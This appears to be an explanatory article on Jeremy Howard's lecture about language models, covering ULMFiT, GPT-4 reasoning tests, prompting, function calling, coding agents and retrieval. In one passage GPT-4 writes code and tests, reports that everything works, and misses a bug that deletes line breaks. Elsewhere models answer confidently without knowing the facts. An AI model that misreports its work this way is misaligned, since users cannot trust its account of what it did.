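# Jeremy Howard's "A Hackers' Guide to Language Models" and fast.ai's teaching on large language models

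## The talk and its starting point: predicting words requires knowledge

*A Hackers' Guide to Language Models* is a ninety-minute video lecture that the data scientist and teacher Jeremy Howard released in September 2023. It teaches programmers to work with language models. These models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, which lets them generate text. Howard uses "hackers" to mean people who would rather learn by running code than by reading theory, not people who break into computers. He works through much of the lecture in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code the viewer can run.

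Howard earned a philosophy degree in Melbourne while working long hours as a management consultant, founded an email company, and later became president and chief scientist of Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions. *About fast.ai* lists him as the top-ranked competitor there two years running. In 2016 he and the mathematician Rachel Thomas founded fast.ai, a small group that does research, writes software and gives free online courses in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In *Launching fast.ai*, Howard (2016) argued that doctors and other specialists should use the technology themselves because they know which problems matter in their field and have the data. fast.ai teaches practice before theory. In *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, Howard and Gugger (2020) have readers adapt a language model in chapter 10 and explain what is inside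 one only in chapter 12.

The lecture follows the same approach. Howard spends a quarter of an hour on what a language model is, then turns to what GPT-4, then the best model, could and could not do. After that he writes programs that use OpenAI's models, runs other models on his own hardware, searches documents and trains a model further. The programmer Simon Willison recommended the lecture in his blog post *A Hackers' Guide to Language Models* (2023) to experienced Python programmers who were starting to experiment with language models. The notebook is free to download from fast.ai's GitHub page, *Hackers' Guide to Language Models*. Posit's *A hackers guide to open source LLMs* (2023) is a shorter conference version from the same month.

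### Pandas, frogs and tokens

In his first demonstration, Howard gives text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, an opening sentence he had made up the day before about coming back to a panda breeding facility after a rain of live frogs. The model continues the story by saying that the pandas were happily playing and eating the frogs. The website he uses can display the probabilities of possible next words. After "The pandas were", "happily" had a probability of about 20%, and the alternatives included "having", "out" and "playing". After "the frogs that", "had" was almost certain.

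At each step, the model computes only a list of probabilities like this one. A separate rule picks an entry, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes a new list for the longer text. If the rule always picks the most probable entry, the same opening should lead to the same story. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the story changes from run to run. On a second try, for example, Howard got frogs perched on the pandas' heads.

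The entries are tokens, the units a language model reads and predicts. A token can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. On Howard's screen, "pandas" appears as two tokens, "pand" and "as". He then runs OpenAI's tokenizer on "they are splashing" and gets four numbers, which stand for "they", " are", " spl" and "ashing" in a fixed vocabulary. The space before a word is part of that word's first token, so the tokens can be joined again without guessing where words begin.

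### ULMFiT's three stages

Howard tells his viewers that a program that merely continues text is not much use without further training. He then turns to his own work on Universal Language Model Fine-tuning (ULMFiT), a three-stage training method he devised in 2017. Howard and Ruder (2018) published it in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Howard concentrated on the algorithm, and Sebastian Ruder on the experiments and the writing. Their aim, modest by later standards, was a program that sorts texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

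The first stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a broad collection of text. Howard and Ruder used 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. Training compares the network's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to make that word more probable. In the second stage, the same network continues to predict the next word, but in text from the task itself, such as film reviews, which don't need to be labelled. For the third stage, Howard and Ruder added two new layers that turn the network's internal state into a classification, and trained the whole network on labelled reviews.

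Stages two and three are both fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. This can erase what the model learned earlier, and much of what is new in the paper is meant to prevent that. Each layer learns 2.6 times more slowly than the layer above it. The overall learning rate rises briefly and then declines over a much longer period. In the third stage, training starts with only the top layer and adds one more layer with each pass through the data.

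On IMDb, a standard set of film reviews, ULMFiT misjudged 4.6% of the test reviews, against 5.9% for the best earlier methods. The 4.6% result combines two models, one of which reads backwards; a single model got 5.3%. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reran the published code and got somewhat worse results. Howard and Ruder say in their summary that ULMFiT cut errors by 18–24% on the majority of six datasets, but their own tables show reductions of that size on only three. Errors fell by 5% and 2% on two others, and on the last, a small set of questions, the gain was not statistically significant. The reduction in labelled data is more impressive. With 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels.

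Howard and Ruder also left out one stage at a time, on three of the datasets, to see what each contributed:

| Error on held-out examples | IMDb (film reviews) | TREC-6 (questions) | AG (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |
| No Wikipedia pre-training | 5.63% | 10.67% | 5.52% |
| No second stage | 6.99% | 6.38% | 6.09% |

General text helped most when the task had little text of its own. On TREC-6, which has only about 5,500 training questions, the error nearly doubled without training on Wikipedia. On film reviews, skipping the second stage hurt about three times as much as skipping Wikipedia.

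Sources differ on the size of the network. In the lecture, Howard remembers it having about 100 million parameters (weights), while the notes to Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning*, a 2023 podcast interview with him, give 24 million. The paper describes three layers of 1,150 units but doesn't include a total parameter count. The network also has 400 weights for each vocabulary entry, so a list of 10,000 words adds 4 million weights and a list of 200,000 adds 80 million. The two figures may differ because they assume vocabularies of different sizes.

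In the lecture, Howard maps ULMFiT's three stages onto the making of ChatGPT. The first stage fits well, since developers still pre-train models by prediction, though on a large part of the internet instead of Wikipedia. He matches the second stage to instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses. Both continue next-token prediction on a narrower set of texts, but ULMFiT's second stage used film reviews, so it taught the network how reviews tend to read, not how to answer requests. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard called the stages pre-training, mid-training and post-training. "Mid-training" describes ULMFiT's second stage better than instruction tuning does, since the term usually means more prediction on selected text.

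The third match is the loosest. Howard pairs ULMFiT's classifier with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. A model that has gone through RLHF can still write sentences, whereas the classifier can only give a label. RLHF also learns from people's choices between two answers rather than from correct labels. In both cases, human judgements about the end task come last. Howard was not much attached to the three-step approach by then. He told Latent Space that it was "actually wrong", and that developers should mix instructions, exercises and code into the training from the start and never drop any of it.

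### From prediction to knowledge

All this pays off only if pre-training puts something into the network that later stages can use. Howard's case that it does comes to four steps, though he does not number them:

1. To predict the next word of any sentence well, a system has to know a great deal: that there are objects, that they affect each other over time, that people have names and films have directors, how to solve a maths question.
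2. Training rewards good prediction.
3. A deep network has enough layers and weights to build abstractions on top of other abstractions.
4. So a network that predicts well enough will contain a hierarchy of abstractions about the world, and fine-tuning can bring out the abilities that rest on it.

This conclusion holds only if the network predicts well enough. Howard immediately adds that there is no guarantee a given network will, and that getting one to do so takes a lot of work.

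He also describes the result as compression, and prediction and compression are exactly linked. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store, because a token given probability p takes −log₂ p bits. "Happily", at 20%, takes about 2.3 bits, and a nearly certain "had" takes almost none. It helps the model to learn regularities in the world that show up in text, such as that mothers are older than their sons or that vetoes come from presidents, because each one saves bits in many places.

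Howard's example comes from the Wikipedia article on Alfred Hitchcock's film *The Birds*. A woman has ended her relationship with Mitch because of his cold, overbearing mother, "who dislikes any woman in Mitch's ...". The next word should be a noun, and a woman could be in Mitch's closet or his house, but the right word is "life". Howard says that choosing it requires being "pretty thoughtful", since the reader has to understand that the sentence is about a possessive mother and her son's girlfriends, not about physical location.

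"Any woman in his life" is a stock English phrase, so a program that had only counted which words tend to follow "woman in his" might well rank "life" first without any notion of mothers or jealousy. The example is therefore consistent with Howard's conclusion, but also with the rival one, that surface statistics are enough. A better test would be a sentence where the stock phrase is wrong and the right word can be predicted only from the plot.

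Howard restated his hypothesis in the 2026 interview. He argued that a system could not do a good job of finishing a sentence about a bill that the US president of 1956 vetoed unless it knew the president's name, the idea that there are presidents, and the more basic ideas of leaders, groups and people. Scarfe countered with the rival view that models know things in "quite a superficial way", through many statistical relationships that happen to generalise very well. Howard agreed that the generalising was miraculous but did not address the objection, and the conversation moved on to creativity. The weak point of his argument is its first step, which assumes that nothing simpler than knowledge would predict as well.

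The ULMFiT results do not settle whether predicting words requires knowledge of the world. Pre-training on Wikipedia halved the error on TREC-6, so the model learned something useful from it, but that might have been grammar and word associations. Howard and Ruder claim only that language modelling captures linguistic properties, such as long-range dependencies between words, and they end by calling for studies of what knowledge a pre-trained model holds.

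Researchers who looked inside networks have since found evidence on both sides. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is what one would expect from Howard's argument. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several larger models do arithmetic and found a collection of rough rules, each good for certain patterns of numbers, rather than a general method of adding. Together, these rules usually produce the right answer. Good prediction therefore seems to require something that functions as knowledge in the cases training covers. It can be a model of the board or a set of shortcuts, and the quality of the predictions alone is not enough to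 tell which.

This may not matter much for Howard's purposes. He traces the idea behind ULMFiT to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without speaking the language. Howard thinks the best reply is that the room does understand, but he told Latent Space that he is not very interested in whether such a system "is" intelligent. He wanted to know what latent capabilities it would have and whether fine-tuning could bring them out.

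### How much was new

Howard says in the lecture that the ULMFiT paper "basically laid out what everybody's doing". *About fast.ai* makes the stronger claim that ULMFiT is at the heart of all of today's major language models, but the earlier literature supports a weaker claim.

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, had already trained a network at Google to predict the next word and then fine-tuned all of it on labelled examples. Their language-model version got 7.64% of IMDb reviews wrong according to their table, or 8.98% according to their text. Howard and Ruder credit them with proposing the idea first but object that it needed millions of documents from the task's own field. That is true of Dai and Le's best result on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which used 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, but not of their IMDb work, which used a training set of 75,000. Others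 soon adopted the method. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) started from a language model pre-trained in Dai and Le's way, and its method was one of two that shared the 5.9% record ULMFiT beat. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) used pre-trained language models in systems that write text, which are closer to chatbots than classifiers are.

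Howard replied in the 2026 interview that Dai and Bryan McCann had "missed the key point", which is that the pre-training text has to be general. This is fair to say of Dai and Le, who used reviews to learn about reviews. But as Howard and Ruder describe it, McCann's 2017 method pre-trained on translation, with 7 million sentence pairs, and then passed the result as fixed inputs to a new model trained from scratch on its task. The lack of fine-tuning across the whole network was at least as big a gap in McCann's method as the lack of general text.

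ULMFiT combined general pre-training with fine-tuning that preserved what the model had learned, and showed that the same method worked on six tasks. *Low-Shot Classification* (2019) calls it "one of the first popular applications" of fine-tuning in language processing, which seems about right. When Alec Radford of OpenAI announced the first GPT in 2018, a single language model that could be fine-tuned for many tasks, he named ULMFiT among three inspirations. By Howard's account, Radford later told a *New York Times* reporter that he had been fairly sure pre-training on a large general corpus would not work until he read the ULMFiT paper. But the first GPT used a transformer, a different kind of network, and the 2018 ULMFiT paper includes neither instruction tuning nor learning from human preferences.

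## Why GPT-4 gave wrong answers, and which limits were real

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model gained in pre-training, and so can rewording a request. A wrong answer from GPT-4 could therefore mean either that the model lacked the ability to answer or that the request failed to bring it out. Howard argues that critics often blamed the model when the fault lay in the request, but he also describes limits that he thinks were real.

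### Retesting "GPT-4 Can't Reason"

A month before the lecture, Arkoudas concluded in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning". The paper covers 21 problems, not the 25 Howard remembers. Arkoudas made up most of them and altered the rest so that GPT-4 couldn't just recall the answers. He also judged the explanations, since a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems. The paper examines transcripts closely but reports no scores from repeated trials. Arkoudas warns that GPT-4 may answer the same question differently on another run, though he found the errors tended to recur.

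Howard gave GPT-4 the first three problems he came across in the paper. In one, a woman called Mable has a heart rate of 75 at 9 a.m. and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 p.m., and she dies at 11 p.m. The task is to say whether she was alive at noon. In the paper, GPT-4 replies that it can't be certain and adds a remark about healthcare professionals. In the reply Howard shows, GPT-4 treats the question as a riddle, summarises the facts and concludes that she was alive. He says it also solved another of the problems.

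He also tried two riddles he had recently seen online. In the first, Sally has three brothers, each brother has two sisters, and the question is how many sisters Sally has. GPT-4 correctly answered one, because Sally is herself one of the two. The second starts with a diamond in a thimble in a coffee cup. Someone puts the cup on a bed, turns it upside down, turns it back and carries it to the kitchen. GPT-4 correctly answered that the diamond had probably fallen out in the bedroom. Howard says that almost every time he checks a claim that GPT-4 can't do something, he finds that it can.

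These successes show that "can't" was too strong for these problems. They don't explain why Arkoudas got a different answer about Mable. That could have happened because GPT-4 picks its words partly at random, because OpenAI changed the model between the two attempts, or because Howard had his own standing instructions switched on.

The two men also draw opposite conclusions from mixed results. Howard takes a success as evidence of an ability. Arkoudas argues that anyone who consistently makes certain basic mistakes must lack the concept involved, and that even a long list of flawless answers elsewhere would make him suspect memorisation. He once asked GPT-4 for a case in which every P is a Q but something is a P and not a Q, which is impossible. GPT-4 gave the number −2, with P as "even" and Q as "positive", although −2 shows that not every even number is positive. After a follow-up question,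 it gave two more examples and then wrote that there might be no such case. When he asked for a proof either way, it produced a supposed proof that such a case exists.

### What training rewards and how to prompt around it

Howard traces the errors to training. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting the likely next word in internet text, which is full of fiction, jokes and mistakes. Instruction tuning aims at correct answers, but the people who then compared GPT-4's answers tended to prefer confident ones and often couldn't recognise wrong ones. At one point he says that no stage trained GPT-4 to be correct, but this overstates his own account, in which instruction tuning does have that aim. Developers have since added training closer to what he thought was missing. DeepSeek, for instance, rewarded its R1 model for reaching the right answer to maths problems.

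If a model continues a text in the style of what came before, a user can start with text that good answers tend to follow. Howard does this with custom instructions, which ChatGPT places before every request. He tells GPT-4 that it is brilliant at reasoning, on the theory that such words tend to come before high-quality text. He also asks it to mention when there may be no correct answer, to counter the raters' preference for confident answers.

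Another instruction asks for a few sentences of background before the answer. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If the first token of a reply is the answer, the model has had one pass through its layers to find it. If it writes 200 tokens of background first, it gets 200 more passes, and each can use the tokens already written. The background can help only if it comes before the answer. It wastes time on simple questions, such as how to count rows in pandas, a Python library for tables of data, so Howard's instructions include a code, "vv", that asks for a short reply.

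Howard also advises users not to argue with a model that has made a mistake. Web pages that contain something stupid tend to continue with more of the same, so a wrong answer left in the conversation makes further wrong answers more likely. He recommends using ChatGPT's edit button to change the original request, which removes the mistake from the text the model reads. Arkoudas, by contrast, regards the model's reply to a correction as part of the test, because a person who can reason should be able to use a correction. Howard's advice makes GPT-4 more useful, but it also implies that the model was bad at using corrections.

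Rewording a prompt doesn't help when the information was never in the training data. Howard's main example is asking GPT-4 about itself, such as how OpenAI trained it or how much text it can take in at once. When OpenAI collected the training data, nobody had yet written about how GPT-4 was made, and he thinks the later stages of training probably didn't cover it either. GPT-4 also knew nothing about events after September 2021, and very little about what was at a given web address. It usually answered anyway. Howard calls this hallucination and explains that the model completes the sentence with whatever seems most likely, in the confident tone that raters liked. These limits were real, but they don't show that GPT-4 couldn't reason, because they came from missing facts that a developer can supply.

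### The altered river puzzle

Howard's best example of a reasoning failure is a puzzle that Steve Newman had sent him. A traveller has to take a cabbage, a goat and a wolf across a river, one at a time. The traveller can't leave the goat with the cabbage, or the cabbage with the wolf. In the well-known version, the wolf eats the goat and the goat eats the cabbage, so the goat is the one that can't stay with either of the others. Here it is the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings:

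| Crossing | What the traveller carries | What stays behind unattended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cabbage over | Goat and wolf |
| 2 | Nothing back | Cabbage |
| 3 | Wolf over | Goat |
| 4 | Cabbage back | Wolf |
| 5 | Goat over | Cabbage |
| 6 | Nothing back | Goat and wolf |
| 7 | Cabbage over | Nothing |

The plan is the familiar one with the goat and the cabbage swapped, so the cabbage is never left alone with the goat or the wolf.

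GPT-4's first answer took the goat over first, which leaves the wolf with the cabbage. Howard asked it to repeat the constraints and check whether its first step broke one. Its reply described that step as a mistake, then gave the same step as the correction. When he objected again, it switched to taking the wolf first, which leaves the goat with the cabbage, and then went back to the goat. Howard says that the classic puzzle appeared so often in GPT-4's training data that the model reproduced the familiar text despite the new conditions.

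Howard eventually got a correct answer with a new prompt and his custom instructions, though he says it took a lot of effort. In the prompt, he told GPT-4 that people sometimes read too quickly, miss a detail, apply a pattern and get the wrong answer, and that it did the same. He warned it not to fall for the trick that was coming, then gave it the puzzle. This time GPT-4 correctly said to take the cabbage first.

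The success suggests that GPT-4 could solve the puzzle, since seven legal crossings in a row are unlikely to be luck. But the prompt contained a strong hint, which Howard could give only because he already knew that the obvious answer was wrong. Someone with a real problem usually doesn't know that. Giving GPT-4 the same warning with the classic puzzle would have helped show whether it read the conditions more carefully or merely avoided the usual answer. Posit's shorter version of the talk leaves out the river puzzle, so its viewers hear that a failure "might be user error" without seeing how much work it took to correct this one.

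If Howard's diagnosis is right, models should do badly when someone makes a small change to a famous puzzle. Two years later they still did. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance collapsed on slightly modified logic puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues) tests for the same failure using simple problems with subtly changed conditions. A blogger at Global Nerdy asked ChatGPT a question involving a wolf, a goat and a burrito, and got instructions for ferrying all three over a river, despite never having mentioned wanting to cross it.

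### How often, not just whether

A single success can show that an ability exists, but users also need to know how often it works. Howard chose his own examples and mostly shows one run of each. "User error" is also too convenient an explanation, because if every wrong answer is blamed on the prompt, no result can count against the model. Testers can avoid this problem by settling the wording in advance, asking many times, and changing details that shouldn't matter.

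Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with a riddle much like the Sally one. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 the question sixty times for each of four pairs of numbers. It was right almost every time with one pair and almost always wrong with another, and it averaged about 48% correct over all four.

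This could explain much of the disagreement between Howard and Arkoudas. Two people who tested GPT-4 with different pairs of numbers could reach opposite conclusions about whether it could solve the riddle. Asking several times and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, because that answer was wrong for the pairs it struggled with. Prompts that asked the model to think carefully didn't remove the swings in accuracy either, so Howard's advice to let a model write more didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4 did have the component skills, since the swings mostly disappeared when Nezhurina and colleagues kept Alice's family but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer.

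They also found that a good score on a published riddle can be misleading. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after the problem was published. The model solved nearly all of the original versions but did badly on a similar, then-unreleased problem about Alice and Bob. They suspected that the original was in its training data. To see whether this was plausible, they fine-tuned a small open model on the original, and it showed the same pattern.

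Models that write out long reasoning did better but were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a standard set of competition maths problems and 59% on a version of the riddle about friends. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch between hard benchmarks and easy problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, though Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI had trained them on similar questions. The models in these tests are at least a generation old, so the percentages are out of date, but the method still applies to newer models.

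### From "outside the box" to the training distribution

In 2023, Howard said that language models excel when they don't have to think "too far outside the box". He thought they were good at creative tasks but "not great" at unfamiliar reasoning and logic problems. By March 2026, he was making a broader claim about what they can do in principle. When he was asked in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* whether they can extrapolate outside their training distribution (the range of material and patterns their training data covers), he answered, "no, they can't".

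Howard compares a language model to a curve fitted to data points, which follows the data where there is some and shoots off in wild directions where there is none. For example, the parabola through a sine wave's values at 0°, 90° and 180° is y = x(180 − x)/8100. At 45°, between those points, it gives 0.75, close to the true value of 0.71. At 360°, well beyond them, it gives −8, but the true value is 0. Howard says that a language model does the same thing in many more dimensions.

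Howard's main evidence comes from his own research and development work. Several times a day, he sees a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid", which he takes as a sign that he has left the training distribution. He explains impressive results as recombination. When Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, he called it a translation of existing compilers into another programming language. He says it even reproduced a design choice that Chris Lattner, who wrote the original, now regards as a mistake. Mathematicians had told him that AI's recent solutions to Paul Erdős's problems were similar, in that they were new but combined closely related work. But he said the training distribution is so large that nobody really knows yet how far recombination can go, and that a model can go outside it but "won't do it well".

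Howard doesn't say in advance where the boundary lies. If "inside" includes anything a model could make by combining what people have written, it is hard to think of a problem that is clearly outside. If he decides a problem was outside only after the model fails on it, the boundary doesn't explain the failure. The curve doesn't help much, because it has one input and anyone can see where the data stop. With thousands of dimensions, almost any new text differs in some way from every training example, so nearly every request involves some extrapolation.

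The river puzzle doesn't fit the claim very well either. It is about as close to familiar text as a problem can be, and GPT-4 failed because of that closeness. Howard's 2023 explanation, that a common answer overrides the stated conditions, helps predict where errors will occur, unlike the description "outside the training distribution".

GPT-4 may also have failed at Howard's work for the simpler reason that it lacked background information. Someone doing original research knows which approaches have already failed, what the unusual parts of the code are for and what would count as success. A model has none of this background unless the user supplies it. Without it, the model may give a sensible answer to a more ordinary question, which would look stupid to the person who asked. Howard could test this explanation by supplying much more background and seeing whether the failures went away.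 Changing the prompt was enough to correct GPT-4's answer to the river puzzle.

Results since the interview count against the strong form of the claim. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions.

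Nobody had found a counterexample before, so the model can't have translated one from its training data, as Howard thinks Claude did with the compiler. Howard could reply that it combined known techniques, and it may have, but human mathematicians do this too. If combining known techniques can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, being restricted to it isn't much of a limit.

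## Writing code, searching documents and fine-tuning

A programmer can make up for some of a model's limitations by running code for it, giving it documents or training it further. Howard spends the second half of the lecture on these methods.

### What the program sends and what comes back

Howard starts with a short program that sends text to GPT-3.5. He uses the system prompt, the programmer's version of custom instructions, to request Australian slang. When he asks what money is, he gets a reply comparing it to the oil that keeps the machinery of the economy running. For a follow-up question, the program has to resend the whole conversation, including the model's reply.

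Howard shows this by replacing the model's reply with an invented one, that money is like kangaroos, and then asking, "Oh, really? In what way?" The model generates an explanation that kangaroos carry their joeys in a pouch and money carries value around. OpenAI's server had stored nothing between calls, so the altered conversation was the only history the model had. Resending the history with each request also makes long chats expensive. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the tenth request contains about 2,000 tokens, and the ten requests together contain about 11,000. OpenAI has since added an option to keep the history on its servers, but customers still pay for it as input.

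Function calling uses the same exchange of messages. Howard's main example is 12 factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 12:

1. The program sends the question along with a description of a function, `python`, that runs code and returns the result. The description gives the function's name, purpose and inputs.
2. Instead of an answer, the model returns a request to call `python`, with a few lines of code that compute the factorial.
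3. The program asks Howard whether to run the code. He agrees, and it gets 479,001,600.
4. The program sends the whole conversation again with the result added, and the model puts the answer in a sentence.

The last step is optional, since the program already has the number. The model only writes a request in a format the program can parse, and the program controls what gets run. Howard added the permission step because he didn't want his computer to run whatever code GPT-4 produced.

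Whether the model requests a function depends on the function's written description, so Howard treats that description as the most important part of the code. In an earlier test, he had to push GPT-4 to use his adding function, because it could add 6 and 3 without help. It might have been able to give 12 factorial without help too, since many web pages list it. Function calling is more useful for calculations that nobody has published. Today's coding agents repeat the same loop many times, with functions that read files, edit them and run tests.

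### From a Markdown splitter to a slot machine

ChatGPT already had such a tool in 2023, Advanced Data Analysis, which wrote and ran Python code. Howard wanted a faster way to split all of Wikipedia at its third-level Markdown headings (###). GPT-4 wrote the code and tests, ran the tests and reported that everything worked. Howard noticed that the code was deleting line breaks and asked for a fix and better tests, but he gave up after several repairs failed. He concluded that the tool could not replace programmers.

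GPT-4 did other jobs well. It wrote a script that read the text in a screenshot, and it turned a messy copy of OpenAI's price page into a table on the first attempt. The splitter went wrong partly because GPT-4 had written both the code and the tests, and both missed the same requirement. Howard caught the mistake because he knew what the output should look like.

By 2026, models could finish much harder tasks, but their results were still hard to check. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard describes repairing IPykernel, the component of more than 5,000 lines of code that runs Python in Jupyter notebooks. A new version kept crashing at random even though its tests passed. After two weeks of switching between OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5.3 Pro, he had what he believes is the only version that works correctly, but he had learned little about how it worked. He couldn't tell whether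 it leaked memory or whether a small change elsewhere would break it, and he didn't know whether to risk his company's product on it.

Howard's alternative is Solveit, a programming environment with its own course, *How to Solve It With Code*. He previewed it in 2024 and opened a new version in November 2025. He explains the design in *Build to Last* (2025), an article based on a conversation with Chris Lattner. The user and the AI share a live Python session, and both can see the same code, data and results. The user builds a small piece, runs it and understands it before adding the next. People using a coding agent often describe a whole task and get back files they never read. Howard says he feels energised after using Solveit and drained after using agents. His evidence is mostly his own experience and his students' praise, and he has a commercial interest in Solveit.

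In the same conversation he likened coding agents to "a gambling machine". Howard told Scarfe that AI coding is "like a slot machine" because the user adjusts the prompt, pulls the lever and occasionally wins a feature. Thomas (2026) developed the idea in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means generating large amounts of code with AI, often without intending to read it. Thomas notes that a modern slot machine can play a winning tune when a player bets 20 cents and gets back only 15. A new feature can likewise feel like a win even if its hidden bugs later outweigh its benefits.

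The comparison with gambling is a good reason not to trust programmers' impressions of their own productivity, but it doesn't show that coding agents make them less productive on average. A casino sets the odds against the player, while the odds with a coding agent could be good and can improve with each new model, so the effect on productivity still has to be measured.

### Was there only a "tiny uptick"?

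Howard told Scarfe that "we've actually just done a study of this" and that it found a "tiny uptick" in what people were shipping. He didn't name the study, but it is almost certainly *So where are all the AI apps?* by Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), which his company, Answer.AI, published on the day the interview came out.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal counted packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Apart from spam and malware, they saw no clear rise in new packages after the release of ChatGPT. They also looked at how often the 15,000 most downloaded packages were updated in their first year. The median was 6 updates for packages first released in 2014, 10 for those from 2019 and 13 for those released after ChatGPT, so the increase had begun well before AI coding tools. The exception was popular packages about AI, which had 21 to 26 updates, compared with about 10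 for other popular packages. Their developers may have been better at using AI, or may just have had more funding.

The result soon went out of date. In an April note, Gallagher and Dimmendaal report that PyPI gained more than 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly double the number a year earlier. Their count of updates also needed a year of history for each package, so it mostly missed the effect of the stronger agents that arrived in late 2025. The number of new phone apps jumped similarly. In *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, Tilley reports that Apple's App Store gained 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

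Howard's claim was about "high quality" software, and more software isn't necessarily more useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues that found more new applications but no matching rise in total use. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise as much. When firms used agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

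This fits Howard's own experience. He says that a model types perhaps 90% of his code but that he isn't much more productive, because typing was never the slow part. If typing takes a fifth of a programmer's time, even instant typing would make the whole job only 1.25 times as fast.

The evidence on code quality is less favourable to Howard, who expects many companies to fail because they have piled up code they can't maintain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 37,623 proposed code changes from five agents and matched human programmers, and follows the accepted ones for 90 days. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Projects reversed changes by Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often. But 90 days is a short time for design flaws to show, and a per-line figure leaves out the extra work of maintaining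 more lines.

Howard and Thomas also rely on an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Experienced programmers in the experiment took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

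A newer result is harder to reconcile with Howard's view that AI mainly saves typing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. But faster typing alone would hardly explain why people were 1.8 times as fast at a job that consists largely of working out what to change.

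"Tiny uptick" was a fair summary of the data Howard had, but it no longer describes how much software people release. His distinction between typing code and engineering software has held up better. Simon Willison, who recommended the lecture in 2023, uses agents heavily. He says on *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) that typing out code is the only engineering skill that is fading, and that his other skills let him direct agents so quickly.

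### "Who is Jeremy Howard?"

For the rest of the lecture, Howard runs models on his own computer, mostly versions of Meta's Llama 2. They are weaker than GPT-4, but with them he can search private documents and train a model for a particular job. These models are now outdated, as is his advice to buy a used graphics card for about $700.

Howard tests the models on facts about himself. Given the prompt "Jeremy Howard is a", a Llama 2 model with only pre-training describes him as a 28-year-old Australian AI researcher, which gets his age badly wrong. A larger model describes him as a 16-year veteran of Silicon Valley, where he had actually spent ten years. Instruction tuning helps one model answer correctly, but another describes him as a professional poker player.

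Howard then puts his whole 613-word Wikipedia page into the prompt and tells the model to use it when answering. This time the model writes an accurate short biography, which he says is probably better than one he would have written himself. This is retrieval-augmented generation, except that he chose the document by hand.

Howard uses a second model to choose the page automatically. This model turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. He computes embeddings for the question and for the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia pages, his own and Tony Blair's. The question's embedding is closer to that of his own page, so the program should supply that page. For a large collection, a program computes the embeddings once and stores them in a database that can quickly find the nearest ones.

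The method fails when a question depends on what came before. Howard loads some papers into h2oGPT, a free document-search program, and asks about ULMFiT. The program finds the right passages and lists the three stages. When he then asks "What classifier is used?", the answer is about RoBERTa, a different model, and cites sources unrelated to his paper. The program had searched with only the latest question, which doesn't mention ULMFiT. As in the kangaroo example, the history has to be in the text that a model receives. One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before the search.

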